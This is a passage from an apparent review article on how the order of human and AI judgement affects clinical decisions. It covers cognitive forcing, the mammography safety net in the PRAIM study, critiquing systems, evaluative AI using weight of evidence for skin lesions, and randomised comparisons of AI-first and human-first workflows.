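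Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys demanding thought. Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 77 to 57 per cent among high scorers. The fall among low scorers, from 50 to 37 per cent, was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing made both groups much better at choosing which ingredient to remove, but only the high scorers significantly improved at choosing both that ingredient and its replacement.

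High scorers, who benefited most from cognitive forcing, gave it a lower preference rating than the AI-first designs (3.44 versus 3.75), while low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest reserving the strictest forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

### Second readers and the German safety net

Radiologists were using a human-first workflow long before these experiments. Early computer-aided detection software for mammography, introduced in the United States in the late 1990s, came with a rule that radiologists should use it as a second reader. They were to read the mammogram unaided, then display the software's marks and look again. In the MASAI trial, radiologists were similarly told to switch on Transpara's marks at the end of a reading.

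The software used in the German PRAIM study had the radiologist judge first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group of 260,739 women, at least one of them used Vara MG, a commercial system with a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first read the images without marks. If she judged an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

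The AI classified 3,959 examinations in that group as suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, but radiologists saw the alert in only 2,233, because it appeared after a radiologist had judged the examination normal. They accepted 1,077 alerts, just under half. Those cases led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 per cent of all the cancers found in the AI group.

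The study describes these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. That will depend on how many of those women are diagnosed in the following years.

With the safety net, a human-first workflow need not add a step to every case. Radiologists had to reconsider fewer than 1 per cent of examinations. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that triggered the safety net, compared with 30 seconds for those on which the AI made no confident prediction.

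PRAIM was nevertheless partly AI-first. The software also labelled 59.4 per cent of examinations in the AI group "normal", and radiologists could see this label in their list of cases before opening the images. The researchers suggest that the resulting automation bias may have been helpful by discouraging false alarms. The label could also have encouraged radiologists to overlook cancers, but they found 20 among the examinations labelled "normal".

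After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, while recall rates were similar. The safety net's 204 cancers, about 0.8 per 1,000 women, could account for much of the difference. But PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some opened it mainly for examinations it had already labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the evidence is still weaker than that from a randomised trial.

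### Commitment to the first answer

The strongest objection to asking for a provisional judgement is that people then defend it. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists rarely revised their provisional answers, and they cite earlier research on people's reluctance to reverse decisions. In one such study, people felt more regret about decisions they had reversed, even though reversing them led to better outcomes.

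Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiments show that an existing opinion can make a person's final answer less accurate. In the first, 34 students estimated the calories in a named food, saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. They kept their original figure 52.5 per cent of the time, and their final answers were wrong by 76.2 calories on average. Another 33 students saw six estimates without learning what the food was. Their average error was 66.0 calories, because they gave the estimates more equal weight.

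In a second experiment, with 89 people, nobody recorded an initial estimate, but those who knew the name of the food were still less accurate, with an average error of 76.0 compared with 66.1 for those who did not. This suggests that writing the answer down was not the main problem, and that people who knew the name had probably formed an opinion anyway. If so, a doctor who can see the mole may also form an opinion and discount the AI's advice in an AI-first workflow, even though she is not asked for a provisional judgement.

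Supporters of the human-first workflow also reply that a recorded disagreement is useful even if the doctor refuses to change her mind, because the clinic can send the case to someone else. The number of errors this review can catch depends on how independent the doctor's errors are from the AI's. Suppose a doctor and an AI each decide whether to remove 100 moles, and each is right on 80. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 32 moles, including 16 of the doctor's 20 errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they will disagree on only about 6, including 3 of her errors. The other 17 will go unnoticed because the AI has made the same mistakes.

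Some screening programmes have tried asking radiologists to judge first. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, added a commercial AI to standard double reading to flag cases for a further review. This found more cancers than double reading alone. Unlike PRAIM's safety net, which asked the same radiologist to reconsider, the extra review did not rely on her willingness to change her own answer.

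The review probably has to be automatic. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had recorded a provisional answer were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion than those who had seen the AI's output at the start. If doctors could choose whether to have a review, those most committed to their answers could therefore be the least likely to get one.

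The colleague also needs to judge independently. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think a decision through before seeking advice are more likely to reveal their preliminary conclusion, which can anchor the advisor. A doctor who asks "I think this is a melanoma, do you agree?" may get her own opinion back, and the same could happen with an AI that receives her view along with the photograph. To avoid this, the clinic can send the colleague the photograph and the patient's history, and withhold both earlier answers until the colleague has recorded a diagnosis.

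## The case for an AI that weighs evidence instead of recommending

The evidence-evaluating workflow, which need not recommend anything, goes back to the "critiquing systems" that medical researchers built in the 1980s.

### Critiquing systems

Much of the early research on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a particular case, was in medicine. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used rules to diagnose infections and recommend treatment. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, describe critiquing systems, which instead ask the doctor for a plan and then discuss its merits alongside those of reasonable alternatives.

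Perry Miller of Yale, who co-wrote that article, developed ATTENDING, a critiquing system for anaesthetists. The doctor uses menus to describe the patient, the operation and the planned anaesthetic. The program stores the possible plans as a network in which each link is a drug or technique with its own list of risks. The doctor's plan is one path through the network, and the program looks for other paths that carry fewer risks for this patient.

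Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma who may also have low blood volume. His doctor proposes to put him to sleep with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique warns that the drug could tighten his airways because of his asthma, and could lower his blood pressure if his blood volume is low. It then suggests ketamine, which supports blood pressure and opens the airways, but the doctor makes the final choice.

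In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Perry Miller argued that other systems in effect tried to tell a physician how to practise medicine, and that a critique had social, medical and medicolegal advantages. The same year, Langlotz and Shortliffe addressed the related problem of resolving conflicts between a program's advice and the preferences of a reasonably competent user. In *Optimizing Radiologic Workup*, Swett, Rothschild and colleagues applied critiquing to the choice of radiology tests.

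Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, gives three reasons for software to critique a doctor's plan instead of recommending one. Doctors tended to reject software that they found intrusive, slow or a challenge to their judgement, but a critiquing system can stay silent until it detects a significant problem. Medicine also seldom has one correct approach, and a critique can allow for several. Finally, a recommendation is of little use to a doctor who decides against it, because the program gives her no further help once she departs from its plan.

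Gertner was designing a critiquing interface for TraumAID, a program that planned the care of patients with gunshot and other penetrating wounds. Expert judges had rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, and TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4. These figures could equally support an AI-first design, since the program's plans were rated better than the doctors' care. Gertner argued for critiquing mainly on the grounds that doctors would not simply follow the plans, and should not have to give up their own judgement to get help.

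A critique can also contain a recommendation. VQ-ATTENDING, a later program for patients on ventilators, commented on a plan to leave the oxygen setting at 60 per cent for a patient whose blood oxygen was dangerously low. It suggested that 100 per cent might be worthwhile until the patient was stable. The doctor had proposed a plan first and kept control of the decision, but she now knew which setting the program had suggested. Rennels and Miller describe these systems as research prototypes, so the systems offer little evidence on how critiquing would work in ordinary care.

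### Bluster and Prudence

Tim Miller's 2023 proposal resembles critiquing, although he came to it through research on explainable AI, which tries to make a model's reasoning understandable to its users. He imagines two friends who have both shown excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never recommends a decision.

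When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between Bluster and Prudence, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence about which software people would choose, because nobody in the audience had to do the extra thinking that Prudence requires. Miller expects people in experiments to choose the tool that gives them less work.

Most AI decision support resembles Bluster, and Miller has two objections to it. The first is that it takes control from the person, because the software decides which option to discuss. Suppose the software recommends "naevus" and the doctor suspects melanoma. A typical explanation gives reasons for the naevus and reasons against the melanoma. It leaves out the evidence for melanoma, which she needs to test her own idea. Gertner had seen the same problem in expert systems. Miller thinks cognitive forcing doesn't solve this problem either,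 because after the pause the AI still explains only its own answer.

His other objection is that recommendations do not fit how people reason when making decisions. Before developing this objection, he proposes six criteria for good decision support, five of which draw on earlier work by the decision researchers Yates and Potworowski. The table gives his ratings of three designs.

| The tool helps people to... | Recommendation with explanation | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
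|---|---|---|---|
| Identify options and narrow them down | No | Partly | Yes |
| See the possible outcomes of each option | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Judge which outcomes are most likely | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| See the effects on the people concerned | No | No | No |
| Make trade-offs between options | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Understand how the tool works and when it fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

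These ratings are Miller's assessment of what each design makes possible, and he did not measure any of them. The criteria also favour tools that cover several options. They leave out speed and the accuracy of the final decision, on which supporters of the AI-first workflow base much of their case. None of the designs helps the doctor decide how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole.

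### How experts reason

Miller's second objection relies on a theory of abductive reasoning, the process of forming and judging possible explanations for an observation. He takes the five steps from the philosopher Charles Peirce. The doctor notices something that needs explaining, such as a mole that has changed colour. She generates hypotheses, then looks for evidence that supports or undermines each. She adopts the hypothesis that best fits what she has seen and what she already knows. If new evidence turns up, she repeats the process.

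An ordinary AI explanation leads the clinician to form hypotheses about how the software arrived at its output, such as "naevus, 78 per cent". She may come to understand the model well but learn little about the mole. Miller argues that giving her evidence on each diagnosis keeps her reasoning focused on the patient.

He builds his framework on the data/frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues (2007) developed from studies of expert decision-makers. A frame is a provisional account of the situation, and a hypothesis is one kind of frame. The data are the observations and what the person infers from them. The frame and the data shape each other. For example, a doctor who suspects melanoma looks for a ragged edge, and if she finds a smooth one she may revise her suspicion. In Klein's account, experts intuitively arrive at a few likely frames and then examine them one at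 a time.

Miller therefore wants software to use an expert's intuition. He cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than systematic hypothesis testing. That result supports his warning against overriding intuition, but it raises a problem for his design, which asks doctors to test hypotheses systematically.

His most specific evidence comes from Jenny Rudolph's 2003 thesis on trainee anaesthetists. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who stuck with their initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

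Early commitment looks more favourable in this finding than in most research on anchoring. A first impression can help if the person then tries to disprove it, and an evidence-evaluating screen makes that easier by showing contrary evidence beside the supporting evidence. But the best trainees looked for contrary evidence themselves, and they may also have been more skilled to begin with. The finding therefore does not establish that showing the other trainees this evidence would have made them reason as well.

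### The interaction, step by step

In a January 2024 talk, Tim Miller listed what an interface should do at each stage of abductive reasoning, including helping people construct likely hypotheses, test them and revise them. Applied to the mole, his framework works as follows:

1. The tool narrows the list of diagnoses. It might highlight every diagnosis whose probability is close to that of the most likely one, while hiding the probabilities themselves.
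2. The doctor chooses a diagnosis to examine. She can pick one that the tool did not highlight.
3. The tool shows evidence for and against her choice. In Miller's mock-up, selecting basal cell carcinoma brings up the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence in favour. Its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against.
4. She compares any two diagnoses. She can ask what favours melanoma over basal cell carcinoma even if the model considers a naevus most likely.
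5. She makes the decision and records her reasons. The record should include the alternatives she rejected and any evidence that the tool did not have.

The narrowing in step 1 saves time but can mislead. If the model wrongly leaves melanoma out of the highlighted group, the doctor may not think to select it. Miller suggests that the tool could instead leave the list alone and intervene only when its disagreement with the doctor's answer passes a threshold. PRAIM's safety net worked in a similar way. This approach keeps the AI from influencing the doctor early, but the doctor then sees the AI's view only when the two disagree.

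With control over step 2, however, a doctor convinced that the mole is harmless might open only the page on naevi and concentrate on the evidence in favour. As a possible remedy, Miller's research agenda includes having the tool respond when the doctor picks out evidence for a diagnosis, by pointing to the strongest evidence against it and to other diagnoses that the evidence she picked also supports.

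### Deriving the weight of evidence

Miller's framework doesn't prescribe a single way to calculate evidence. Le and colleagues use the weight of evidence, which follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of a new observation. Let M mean that the mole is a melanoma, N that it is something else, and x that it has a particular feature. Bayes' rule gives

P(M | x) = P(x | M) × P(M) / P(x)

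P(N | x) = P(x | N) × P(N) / P(x)

P(M | x) is the probability of melanoma given the feature, and P(x | M) is the probability of the feature given melanoma. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x):

P(M | x) / P(N | x) = [P(x | M) / P(x | N)] × [P(M) / P(N)]

The left-hand side is the odds of melanoma after seeing the feature. The last bracket is the odds beforehand. The bracket between them, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the feature is in melanomas than in other lesions. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

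log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive when the feature supports melanoma, negative when it counts against melanoma, and zero when the feature is equally common in both groups.

Suppose the doctor starts with a probability of 0.25 that the mole is a melanoma. The mole has irregular pigmentation, which in this invented example appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of other lesions. It also has regular dots and globules, which appear in 10 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of other lesions. The weights below use natural logarithms.

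| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds of melanoma | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| Irregular pigmentation | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | +1.10 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Regular dots and globules | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 | −1.39 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |

The two weights add up to −0.29, so together the features count slightly against melanoma. The total would be the same if the doctor had seen the dots first, so the order cannot anchor someone who adds the weights correctly. A real doctor, though, may well give too much importance to the first weight she reads.

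The weights do not include the starting probability. A weight of +1.10 raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.50, but raises one of 0.01 only to about 0.03. The doctor has to supply the starting probability, which is an advantage if she knows that the patient has had melanoma before, but she may overestimate the risk if she sees a strong positive score and forgets how rare the disease is.

### Independence and the freedom to discount

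Adding the weights assumes that the features are conditionally independent. Among melanomas, knowing that a mole has irregular pigmentation must not change the probability that it has regular dots, and the same must be true among the other lesions. Le and colleagues used a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that makes this assumption.

If the assumption is wrong, the tool can count the same evidence twice. Suppose it also lists an "atypical pigment network", which occurs in exactly the same moles as irregular pigmentation. This feature has the same likelihood ratio of 3 but adds no information. Adding both weights would raise the probability of melanoma from 0.25 to 0.75, when the correct figure is 0.50. The screen would list the two features separately, and the doctor would have to recognise that they were the same evidence.

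The independence assumption is even harder to satisfy with several diagnoses, because "other lesions" is a mixture. Two features might be independent among naevi and among basal cell carcinomas, yet tend to occur together in the combined group if both are common in naevi and rare in carcinomas. Software can avoid this problem by calculating the features' joint probability, but the total is then no longer a sum of separate scores.

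Le and colleagues also let the doctor adjust the total by multiplying each feature's weight by a number that represents its importance to her. Setting the number to 0 for the regular dots removes their effect and returns the probability of melanoma to 0.50. Setting it to 0.5 halves their weight and gives a probability of about 0.33. In practice she would do this in her head, for example by ignoring dense hair.

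The same freedom lets a doctor who is attached to her first diagnosis dismiss every feature that counts against it, even when the evidence is good. The tool cannot check whether her reasons are sound.

### A working tool for skin lesions

*Visual Evaluative AI* describes how EvaSkan produces such evidence from a photograph. Le and colleagues replaced the final classifying layer of two existing image-explanation methods with a weight-of-evidence model. One method finds recurring visual patterns that nobody has named, so the screen lists them as "Feature 1" to "Feature 8". The other looks for 12 named features that doctors use, such as a blue-whitish veil.

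The researchers trained the diagnostic models on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images. When built on the best of three neural networks, the unnamed-feature version had an F1 score of 80.6 per cent and the named-feature version 79.5 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for the original network. With the other two networks, the evidence versions scored about 1 to 4 points lower than the originals. Seven unnamed features were enough to match the best network, which used 2,048.

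Breaking an image down into a short list of evidence therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. But before a doctor could judge the relevance of "Feature 3", she would have to work out from example images what it represents. Named features are easier to discuss, but HAM10000 has no labels for them, so the researchers taught the model to recognise each one from 100 images in a different dataset. The F1 scores measure the accuracy of the model's diagnoses, not whether it correctly identified features such as a blue-whitish veil.

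Le and colleagues tested EvaSkan's models but not its effect on doctors, and left expert evaluation for later work. Their experiments on whether this kind of evidence improves decisions asked lay people to judge house prices.

### The recommendation hidden in the evidence

A tool can recommend an answer without displaying one, as EvaSkan's summed scores illustrate. Suppose melanoma, naevus and basal cell carcinoma start out equally likely, and their total weights are −0.29, +0.89 and −0.84, which correspond to probabilities of about 27, 55 and 18 per cent. The totals therefore give the doctor almost as much information as a screen showing "naevus, 55 per cent".

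The problem is worst when there are only two options. The weight of evidence for "not melanoma" is the weight for melanoma with its sign reversed, so −0.29 for one is +0.29 for the other. The second page adds no information, and the whole display reduces to a single score.

The hidden recommendation may also be worse than an explicit one. Le and colleagues trained EvaSkan's models on 1,000 images of each diagnosis, partly by creating altered copies of images of the rarer ones. That helps a model learn uncommon diseases, but it means the highest total indicates the most likely diagnosis only if all the diagnoses are equally common. Suppose 90 per cent of the moles in a clinic are naevi and 5 per cent are melanomas. A total weight of +2 for melanoma would raise its probability from 5 to 28 per cent. The probability of a naevus could still be 65 per cent, despite a negative total. A doctor who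 went by the highest total would choose melanoma, but a model that accounted for how common each diagnosis is in the clinic would recommend naevus.

Miller's proposal can survive much of this objection. He says that evaluative AI need not give recommendations, and his main concern is that people fixate on a single prominent answer. A doctor who concludes "naevus" from the evidence has also seen what counts against it. She can check each feature in the photograph, discount any the model has misread, and add what she knows about the patient. The screen that reads "naevus, 55 per cent" doesn't give her any features to check.

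Designers can also make the hidden answer less obvious. Le and colleagues describe a scale that replaces exact weights with seven categories, from decisive evidence against a hypothesis to decisive evidence in favour. Leaving out totals would help too. But any display accurate enough to be useful will make some diagnoses look better than others, so the AI will still influence the doctor. If it has misread the image, the evidence it gives her will be misleading.

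### Where Miller would use it

Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by people who have time to explore the options and are ultimately accountable for the result. This describes a doctor deciding whether to remove a suspicious mole, but not a radiologist who reads hundreds of mammograms a week. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale, and that Bluster can be useful when time is short or little is at stake. His proposal therefore does not directly challenge the use of AI in MASAI or PRAIM.

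He also acknowledges a difficulty with his argument. He objects to recommendations partly because people often ignore them and the explanations that come with them. If so, they may ignore evidence too. He replies that people will have more control over what they see, and that evaluative AI follows a process they would go through anyway.

Miller also points out that much of the research on people ignoring explanations involved lay participants with little at stake, so experts might behave differently. But in one of his group's studies, expert board-game players often failed to engage with an AI assistant's recommendations or explanations. Those who did engage sometimes played differently, but the improvement in their decisions was not statistically significant.

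Miller does not expect an evidence-evaluating tool to reduce mental effort. A recommendation condenses a case into the information the software rates as most relevant, while a person using this tool has to look at more of the case. He thinks people may prefer the easier tool even if they make worse decisions with it, and that designers may have to accept this.

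## Does the order of judgement change accuracy?

Researchers can test the effect of timing for any AI output by randomly assigning people to see it before or after they judge the same cases. Fogliato and colleagues did this with veterinary radiologists in 2022, and a trial published in 2026 did it with physicians. In both, the AI-first group scored slightly higher overall, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

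### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays

The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Eleven used the AI-first workflow and eight used the human-first one, with a median of nine years' experience in both groups. Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present, making 1,320 judgements per person.

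The researchers based the correct answers on labels from 10 to 13 expert radiologists who read each image independently. A finding counted as present if at least half of them marked it. The researchers favoured images on which these experts disagreed, so some of these answers are debatable.

Only 91 of the 1,320 findings, about 7 per cent, were present. A radiologist who marked nothing on any X-ray would therefore have been right 93 per cent of the time, more often than either group and only one percentage point less often than the AI. Overall accuracy is not very informative in a task like this, so the table includes other measures.

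| Measure | AI-first | Human-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Present findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Absent findings marked as present | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Flagged findings accepted | 71% | 65% | n/a |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% | n/a |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% | n/a |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the correct answers are most reliable there.

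The AI-first group accepted more of the findings the AI flagged, but only 52 per cent of the flags were correct. Accepting more flags without distinguishing correct from incorrect ones adds almost as many errors as it removes.

The clearest sign of anchoring comes from the 60 per cent cut-off for the flags. A finding that the AI rated with 61 per cent confidence had a red triangle beside it, and one rated 59 per cent did not. The AI-first group marked 48 per cent of findings just above the cut-off and 20 per cent of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. In the human-first group, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent, a jump of 15 points. Some of the jump may reflect real differences between the findings, since the human-first radiologists had judged them before any triangle appeared. But the larger jump in the AI-first group suggests that the triangle itself influenced the radiologists.

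Each finding was either present or absent, so the last two rows of the table also give the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance was 38 per cent in the AI-first group and 34 per cent in the human-first group, while under-reliance was 4 and 6 per cent respectively. The human-first group over-relied less and under-relied more, much as people did under cognitive forcing in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. If these rates held elsewhere, the AI-first order would be more accurate unless the AI erred on more than a third of findings. However, the 4-point gap in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, because the two estimates have standard errors of 2 and 4 points.

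### How little the human-first group revised

The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements, although they had disagreed with the AI on more than a thousand. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which raised the share of flagged findings they accepted from roughly 61 to 65 per cent.

These few changes could have moved the group's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction, so its 90 per cent is very close to what these radiologists achieved alone. Comparing the two orders was therefore almost the same as comparing radiologists with and without the AI, and accuracy still differed by only a point.

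Anchoring was weaker for findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical, meaning that the animal would need immediate care. The AI-first group accepted 67 per cent of the flags on critical findings and the human-first group 65 per cent. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have examined the critical findings more carefully and paid less attention to the triangles. Fogliato and colleagues chose this comparison only after seeing their results, so another study would need to confirm it.

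Radiologists who judged images before seeing the AI's output did not take noticeably longer. The two groups had median times of 139 and 152 seconds per image, and averages of 189 and 191 seconds. Human-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output once it appeared, which fits with how seldom they revised their judgements. Speed varied far more between individuals than between groups, from just over a minute per image for the fastest radiologist to more than six minutes for the slowest.

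### Second opinions and agreement between radiologists

The radiologists could also indicate when they would ask a colleague about a finding in their daily work. Both groups did so for about 1 per cent of findings, but in different circumstances.

| Situation | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist marked the finding, AI did not flag it | 11% | 6% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 22% | 9% |
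| AI flagged the finding, radiologist did not mark it | 2% | 1% |
| Both marked the finding | 1% | 3% |

The AI-first radiologists seem to have sought help when they disagreed with the AI and felt reassured when they agreed. Seeking help is sensible if the AI is usually right, but the reassurance is less justified because their answers were not independent of the AI's. These rates are uncertain, since some participants never asked for a second opinion.

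Radiologists in the AI-first group also agreed more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 in the human-first group. Consistency is useful to a clinic, but readers who have seen the same AI output may also miss more of the same findings.

With only 19 radiologists, the study could not detect small differences in accuracy. The participants also worked from a single image without the animal's history, and knew that no treatment depended on their answers.

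### Physicians diagnosing with GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the two orders on a broader task. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 70 American physicians. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 of the 70 were still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, and together they completed 254. The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions and no additional training. It was asked to propose five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps for each case.

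The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before writing their answers. The 43 in the human-first group first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted both the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and either kept or revised what they had written.

Two physicians marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

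| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human-first group, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Human-first group, final | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the human-first group, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The true difference could plausibly range from a slight advantage for the human-first order to a substantial advantage for the AI-first order.

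Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which they estimated would take 225 cases. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so reliably detecting a difference of 3 points would take about eleven times as many cases, or 2,500. At the rate these physicians worked, that would require nearly 700 physicians. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the orders are equally good.

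The two groups differed in more than timing. The human-first group automatically received a synthesis that set out where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments for and against each diagnosis. In the AI-first group, this synthesis was optional. The human-first system also received the physician's answers before producing its own analysis, and they appear to have influenced it. The 3-point difference therefore combines the effects of the order, the synthesis and the AI's access to the physician's answers.

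### The 75 per cent baseline

The 75 per cent figure for physicians without AI is the average score of the human-first group's own initial answers, not the score of a separate control group. That group's improvement of 6.8 points is therefore measured on the same people and the same cases before and after they saw the AI, which makes the estimate fairly precise (4.0 to 9.6). The AI-first group's improvement of 9.9 points is measured against different people's answers, and its interval is wider (4.7 to 15).

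Initial answers are an imperfect baseline. Some of the human-first group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time, which can help even without AI. The physicians also knew the AI's analysis was coming, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt. A third group working without AI throughout would have made it possible to check both possibilities.

### Final diagnoses and next steps

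The AI-first group had a clearer advantage in the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would determine a patient's care. It scored 8.9 points higher on these than the human-first group (interval 1.1 to 16). The groups did almost equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

This is the trial's strongest result for the AI-first order, but it calls for caution. Final diagnoses and next steps account for only 4 of the 19 marks, and this was one of several secondary outcomes, any of which might have shown a difference by chance. The researchers used a simpler test for it than for the total score, without the same adjustment for differences between physicians. They describe the whole trial as exploratory.

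These physicians still used the AI after judging first, whereas judging first had largely stopped the veterinary radiologists from using it. After the physicians read the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues do not report how each group did when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the trial can't show whether the AI-first group, which scored higher, also over-relied on the AI more.

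The AI-first group was slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the human-first group, but this difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six human-first participants who had not followed the instructions. Removing people from only one group can create a difference, so the original figures are more reliable.

### Two figures for the AI alone

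The trial's abstract gives the AI's own accuracy as 90 per cent, while the results section gives 87. The 90 is probably a median and the 87 an average, because the discussion section reports a median of 89.5 per cent, which rounds to 90. The physicians' scores of 75, 82 and 85 per cent are averages, so 87 is the figure to compare with them.

By that comparison, the AI alone scored 2 points higher than the AI-first group and 5 points higher than the human-first group. The estimate for the AI comes from only 30 answers, five for each case. The scorers counted the first three of the AI's seven next steps, although it had not been told to put the best ones first, so it may have lost some marks because of their order.

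### Access to a model compared with a workflow for using it

Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to a surprising earlier result. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that giving physicians access to an unmodified language model brought no significant improvement over conventional resources, although the model alone did significantly better than the physicians using it. One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked skill and experience in writing prompts.

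The two trials used the same cases and scoring scheme. Physicians without AI had a median score of 74 per cent in Goh and colleagues' trial and 75 per cent in the later one, which suggests that the human-first group had not neglected its initial answers. The models were also about equally good, with medians of 92 per cent in the earlier trial and 89.5 per cent in the later one, so Everett and colleagues attribute their physicians' improvement to the customised workflow.

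In that workflow, the physician pastes in the whole case and receives a full analysis without deciding what to ask. This may account for much of the benefit, because the AI can't correct a mistake if the physician leaves out the relevant facts. Both orders included this step, and the difference between them was smaller than the improvement of either over conventional resources.

However, the comparison between the trials is not randomised. In Goh and colleagues' study, 32 per cent of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later study. The later participants also watched a live demonstration before they began. Greater familiarity with AI could explain part of the improvement, and randomly assigning physicians to the plain or the customised system would show how much.

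### Experiments that favour judging first

Another experiment with physicians contradicts both of these expert studies. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses. Some received the AI's advice together with the clinical information, others after making an initial diagnosis, and a control group had no AI. The physicians who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and the control group was the least accurate.

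Yin and colleagues found that physicians who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, by contrast, judging first made people less inclined to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

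The difference may lie partly in what the AI displayed. Yin and colleagues' physicians saw the AI's reasoning, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only a confidence figure and a triangle. A radiologist who has marked a finding as absent and then reads "64 per cent" learns that the AI disagrees, but not where to look. Thinking aloud may also have made Yin and colleagues' participants more careful than doctors usually are, and so more likely to take the AI's reasoning seriously after answering.

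The human-first order showed a larger advantage among lay people. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles that tend to provoke a quick wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The other puzzle was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to change one's choice of door on a game show.

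Participants could click on three ready-made prompts to see ChatGPT's answers, which were always correct. Those without AI solved 33 per cent of the puzzles, and those who could use it from the start solved 49 per cent. The human-first group solved 38 per cent at the first attempt and 67 per cent after they could consult the AI. The 18-point difference between the AI-first score and the final human-first score was statistically significant, but its confidence interval ran from about 2 to 34 points.

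The experiment is better evidence of whether people consult an AI than of how they respond to its advice. The 41 people who had access from the start clicked on only 26 prompts between them, so at least 15 of them never saw any AI output. The 39 people in the human-first group clicked on 52. Trying a puzzle first seems to have made them more willing to seek help, perhaps because they noticed it was hard. A strict AI-first workflow would have shown everyone the AI's answer without a click.

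ChatGPT was never wrong in this experiment, so nobody could over-rely on it, and following it more often could only help. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how people handle AI errors. Their experiment does show that asking for a provisional judgement can reduce under-reliance, at least when people would otherwise not use the AI.

### Experiments that favour early advice

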